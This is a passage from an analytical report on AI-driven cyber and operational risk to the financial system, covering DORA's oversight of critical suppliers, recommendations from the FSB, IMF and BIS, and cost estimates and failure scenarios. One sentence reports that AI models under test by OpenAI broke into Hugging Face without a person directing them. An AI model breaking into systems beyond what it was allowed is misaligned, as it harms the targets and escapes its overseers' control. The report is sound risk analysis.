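| Companies on that list whose main business is AI models | None | None | Not applicable |
| Strongest power over a supplier | Authorities can make banks suspend their use of it | Regulators can restrict its services to financial firms | Regulators can examine it and take enforcement action |

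The strongest EU and UK powers would be hard to use against a large cloud provider, because ordering hundreds of banks to leave the same cloud at short notice could cause the failure the order was meant to prevent. EU supervisors can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The total would be at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover.

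It is too early to tell how much difference these rules make. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, almost two years after DORA took effect. Nearly three quarters received poor scores. The 92% figure does not show how serious each weakness was, and stricter inspections may uncover more problems even while banks improve.

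The rules also have to address more than AI-assisted attacks. Only about 10% of the 3,383 incidents that authorities recorded in 2025 involved cybersecurity, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*. About half came from system failures. These figures predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

### Are AI model providers covered?

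A bank's regulatory duties cover any AI it uses, wherever it comes from. Shelby explains that DORA treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other technology, so the bank has to test the system and manage its supplier. UK banks also have to include AI in their plans for important services.

Direct oversight of the companies that develop AI models is much weaker. The first EU and UK lists did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft are on both, and supervisors can examine an AI service that either company provides to banks through its cloud business. But if a bank buys access directly from an unlisted developer, supervisors have to work mainly through the bank. The EU and the UK could add such a developer without a new law if enough financial firms came to depend on it.

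The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever they are based, and has stricter rules for the most capable models. The ESRB thinks the act could help address some of the risks, but Shelby argues that it is mainly about whether a system is safe and fair, not whether a bank could manage without it. A model could meet every requirement and still leave hundreds of banks without fraud checks if it went down.

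### What international bodies recommend

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers on 28 August 2026. He called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate threat to the financial system and said that many countries had no system for managing how financial firms deploy advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*). He also urged firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once and to be able to rebuild from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

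Adrian and colleagues made seven recommendations for the IMF in June. They want authorities to track dependencies shared by many firms and to assess how easily banks could replace a major cloud or AI provider. They also call for joint planning with the energy and telecom sectors, standard incident reports, international cooperation on testing AI models, and enough skilled staff at banks and supervisors. They say crisis exercises should test whether staff can repair the computers and whether a technical failure would leave banks short of money.

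The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) puts more emphasis on using AI for defence. In a September paper for the BIS, Yong highlights AI's ability to detect flaws and attacks faster and speed up the response to incidents. One BIS project is developing AI tools to help authorities assess how well financial firms could withstand attacks.

None of these bodies can force a country to follow its advice. Even where governments have passed laws, progress on critical suppliers has been slow. The EU published its first list of them ten months after DORA began to apply, and the UK took about eighteen months. Clancy (2026) reports in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European regulators were advised in December to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The advice on patching addresses a real gap, because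 a bank cannot install a patch that its supplier has not written.

### Objections to the rules

Compliance costs fall hardest on small banks. The ESRB notes that some costs, such as security software, staff and dealing with regulators, do not shrink in proportion to a bank's size. A €2 million programme would take 0.1% of a large bank's €2 billion annual budget, but 10% of a small bank's €20 million budget. EU authorities say each firm should apply their advice in proportion to its size and risk. The ESRB also suggests extending industry schemes for sharing defences, which could reduce the cost but might create another shared component.

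Rules could also push banks towards the same suppliers. A small bank that has to prove its cloud provider is reliable will find this easier with a large company that regulators already inspect. The banking system would then depend more on a few providers, though good evidence on how often this happens is hard to find.

AFME complains that inspections and tests take up the time of the specialists who repair flaws. It asked the ECB to postpone some inspections and tests and cancel a questionnaire. The ECB moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and agreed to consider changes to inspections case by case. AFME represents the supervised firms, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the shortage of specialists is a real constraint.

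AFME also wants firms to be able to fix a flaw before telling anyone, including a regulator, because a leaked report could help attackers. That is reasonable for a flaw in one bank's own software. But if the flaw is in a program that many banks use, the others could remain exposed while they wait for a warning.

Testing firms one at a time can also miss a shared weakness. Suppose ten banks use the same cloud, and each plans to move to the same second cloud if the first one fails. The second cloud has room for only three. Each bank passes its own test because the other nine are not moving that day, but in a real failure all ten would try to move at once and seven would be unable to.

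The DORA registers may not show such overlaps, because some firms do not have to keep a register and, the ESRB warns, the registers can miss indirect suppliers. Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB and the ESRB, said AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). To find the shortage in the ten-bank example, a regulator would have to ask the second cloud provider how many banks it had promised capacity to, or have all ten banks rehearse the move on the same day.

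## How likely is a systemic failure, and how costly could it be?

Systemic failures that last about a day already happen fairly often. The Rogers outage in July 2022, the TARGET outage in February 2025 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal two months later each stopped many payments across a large part of an economy. None caused a financial crisis, in which banks collapse or stop lending. Officials became more worried about that possibility during 2026, but they have mostly described the risk without giving percentages.

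### What the official ratings mean

The ESRB's governing board rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June 2026, up from "elevated" in March, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). These ratings don't show how much the board thinks the risk has grown. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the formal warning it published in July, states that advanced AI raises both the probability and the severity of cyber incidents that affect the whole system, but gives no figures for either. The ESRB expects banks' AI defences to improve over the next few years, which would make part of the danger temporary.

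The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), also from July, describes a "significant increase" in the risks from cyberattacks and operational faults. It sets out three scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Effect on finance |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching causes some outages, but the harm is manageable |
| Middle case | Large firms protect themselves, but a smaller shared supplier or a telecom or energy company fails | Several financial firms lose services at once |
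| Worst case | AI improves quickly, attackers soon get it and firms adapt slowly | Unrepaired flaws pile up, and attacks could disrupt payments, trading and settlement |

The Bank does not say how likely each scenario is. Later evidence suggests attackers are getting capable models quickly. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), ECB economists found that Chinese models matched Claude Mythos Preview on simpler hacking tests four months after its release, but only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests.

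In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents named a cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, and 26% named it as the biggest. These figures measure how many respondents were worried, not how likely a failure is. Every respondent could rank a risk with a 1% annual chance first if the other risks seemed less serious.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, gives more prominence to high AI share prices, government debt and geopolitical tensions than to cyber threats and reliance on a few suppliers. Its foreword describes these last two as adding to operational risk, without giving a probability, and describes banks as well placed to absorb shocks. The same month, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes'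 *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). The two views are compatible because a bank can have plenty of capital and still lose its payment system.

The probability of a systemic failure would be hard to calculate from the available data. The database of attacks that the ECB economists used leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money. Its criteria for including attacks also widened in February 2023, so part of the later rise in recorded attacks may come from counting more kinds. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a BIS bulletin, says the medium-term risk depends on who has the best AI tools, how much computing power they have and what they stand to gain, all of which can change within months.

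### Three estimates of the cost

Published estimates of the cost range from billions to trillions of dollars because they measure different things.

In 2024, the IMF used statistics on past losses to estimate that a once-in-a-decade cyber loss at a financial firm could reach $2.2 billion, up from about $300 million in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), a study for the Spanish research foundation Funcas, quotes this figure. A once-in-a-decade loss has a 10% chance of happening each year. That 10% makes more sense as the chance that the largest loss at any one firm will reach $2.2 billion. If each large bank had a 10% chance, 30 such banks would have about three of these losses a year, far more than the record shows.

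A bank with $100 billion of capital could survive a $2.2 billion loss, but a bank with $2 billion could not.

Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone reported a loss of about $500 million, or 9% of that total. Parametrix's estimate leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world, so the full cost was higher. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of the $5.4 billion.

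Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, published a much larger estimate in 2023. With researchers at the University of Cambridge, it modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. The world economy would lose $3.5 trillion of output over five years, an average of $0.7 trillion a year, or about 0.7% of world output at the time. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The most extreme version can have a weight of no more than about 9%, because a higher weight would push the average above $3.5 trillion.

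| | IMF | Parametrix | Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $2.2 billion | $5.4 billion | $3.5 trillion |
| What it measures | An extreme loss at one financial firm | Direct losses at large US companies | Lost output worldwide |
| Period | A loss expected once in ten years | One outage in July 2024 | Five years after an attack |
| Method | Statistics on past losses | Estimates for a real event | Economic model of an imaginary event |
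| Main assumption | Past losses are a good guide to rare, larger ones | Losses that companies did not publish can be estimated from outside | Trouble in one payments system reduces business worldwide |

The Lloyd's figure is about 650 times the Parametrix one, but an attack on payments would not necessarily be 650 times as bad as the CrowdStrike outage, because a company's loss is not always a loss to the economy. When Delta cancelled flights, some passengers probably bought tickets from other airlines, so part of Delta's loss was a competitor's gain. On the other hand, a bank's accounts do not show the sales a shop loses when it cannot take payments. Adding the three figures would count some losses twice and mix actual costs with hypothetical ones.

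### Reasons to doubt that a crisis is likely

Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, points out that firms and infrastructure operators contain most cyberattacks. The attacks can be expensive without threatening the financial system. The IMF also noted in 2024 that cyber incidents had not so far been systemic.

One reason is that an outage does not normally destroy a bank's assets. Suppose a bank has £50 billion of capital and an outage costs it £20 million a day in compensation, repairs and lost fees. The outage would have to last almost seven years to use up the capital. Most of the outages in this history lasted hours or days. A bank could still fail during a short outage if it ran out of liquidity, but central banks can lend against its assets while engineers repair the fault.

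Danielsson also objects that people discussing AI and finance list possible triggers, such as cyberattacks, faster trading or a fall in AI share prices, when an analysis of systemic risk has to identify the weaknesses that would let a shock spread. Finding a thousand new software flaws, for example, would reveal many ways for an outage to start, but not whether the banks that went unpaid would have enough reserves or could borrow more.

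Test results may also overstate the danger, since the Bank of England notes that nobody was defending the AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

Danielsson warns that each attack the system absorbs makes officials more confident about attacks of that size, even though the same attack could do far more harm during a financial crisis. Officials would already be busy with emergency lending, and investors might take a missing payment as a sign that the bank was insolvent. If the attack disabled the payment system, central bank money might not reach the banks that needed it. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to rate a cyber threat by its severity alone.

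Suppose markets are under acute stress on one day in 100, and there is one serious attack a year. If the attacks come at random, one will fall on a day of stress about once a century. But an attacker can wait for a day of stress. Danielsson adds that a hostile state could create the stress itself, for instance by spreading a false report that a bank is failing.

A long period without a crisis can also make people careless, as the economist Hyman Minsky argued about financial markets. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Working together against new AI enhanced cyber threats* applies his argument to digital systems, where firms that use the same AI models and cloud services may have the same weaknesses.

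AI makes it more likely that many firms will be vulnerable at once. Besides speeding up attacks, it is likely to uncover more flaws, and the ESRB warns that banks' current ways of patching may not keep up. For example, if a bank can test and install 100 critical patches a month but 120 arrive, it will have a backlog of 240 after a year. Other banks that use the same software will have many of the same patches waiting, so one attack could work against all of them.

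Defenders may not be able to fix software flaws as fast as they are found. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software but had reported only 1,596 to the people who maintain the programs. Some of the rest may be false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number, so a well-staffed developer can speed up a lot, though a small supplier may not be able to.

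The evidence that AI can attack real targets has also grown stronger since the Bank finished its report in June. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face is not a bank, but Danielsson describes the break-in as the first known case of AI carrying out a real attack without a person directing it.

The sceptics are therefore right about the past, and their argument about capital still holds for a single bank. It is weaker for a failure at many banks at once, because engineers and central bank staff would have to help all of them.

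### The Funcas scenarios

In a June 2026 study, Rodríguez Fernández estimates the effects of four possible failures by taking real events and assuming that AI makes them faster or wider. He calls the results illustrative and does not estimate how likely the failures are.

| Scenario | Real events used as a guide | Illustrative effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attack on a major global bank and three of its suppliers | CrowdStrike outage and the attack on ICBC's New York brokerage | Direct losses of $1–2 billion or more |
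| False AI-generated reports cause a run on a regional bank | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Customers withdraw 25–40% of deposits in 12 hours |
| Similar AI trading systems all sell after false news | US "flash crash" of 2010 and the market fall of August 2024 | Share prices fall 10–12% in a day |
| A major AI or cloud provider fails for 12–48 hours | CrowdStrike outage | Several major global banks lose services together |

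The bank run looks the most dangerous for a single bank, because it could cause a collapse within a day. Silicon Valley Bank is a close precedent. Its customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023, and were expected to ask for another $100 billion the next day. But about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 60% at the imaginary bank. If only uninsured customers left, a 40% outflow would mean that they withdrew two thirds of their money in half a day, compared with about 27% on the first day at Silicon Valley Bank. The top of the range would therefore require AI to make uninsured customers leave much faster.

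A sudden fall in share prices may do less lasting harm. Markets recovered within a week in August 2024, and most of the 2010 fall reversed the same day. The attack on a global bank would be expensive, but a $2 billion loss would probably not bankrupt it. The failure of a shared provider best matches the concerns of the ESRB and the Bank of England, but it is the only scenario for which Rodríguez Fernández gives no overall figure, suggesting only that direct costs would be similar to those of the CrowdStrike outage.

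### What different odds would mean

Forecasts that put a percentage on a systemic failure are hard to find. The IMF's 10% a year applies to a large loss at one firm, which is a much more common kind of event. A simple calculation shows how much the missing percentage matters. Suppose a failure as costly as the one in the Lloyd's scenario has the same chance of happening every year:

| Chance each year | Chance of at least one in 10 years | Chance of none in 25 years | Average cost a year |
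|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 98% | $3.5 billion |
| 1% | 10% | 78% | $35 billion |
| 3% | 26% | 47% | $105 billion |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | $350 billion |

Internet banking has been common for roughly 25 years, and no failure has been nearly this costly. That record makes a 10% annual chance unlikely but doesn't rule out 3%. Going 25 years without such a failure is only about twice as likely at an annual chance of 0.1% as at 3%, but the average annual cost is 30 times as high at 3%. If AI has raised the chance since 2025, most of those 25 years are weak evidence of the current risk.
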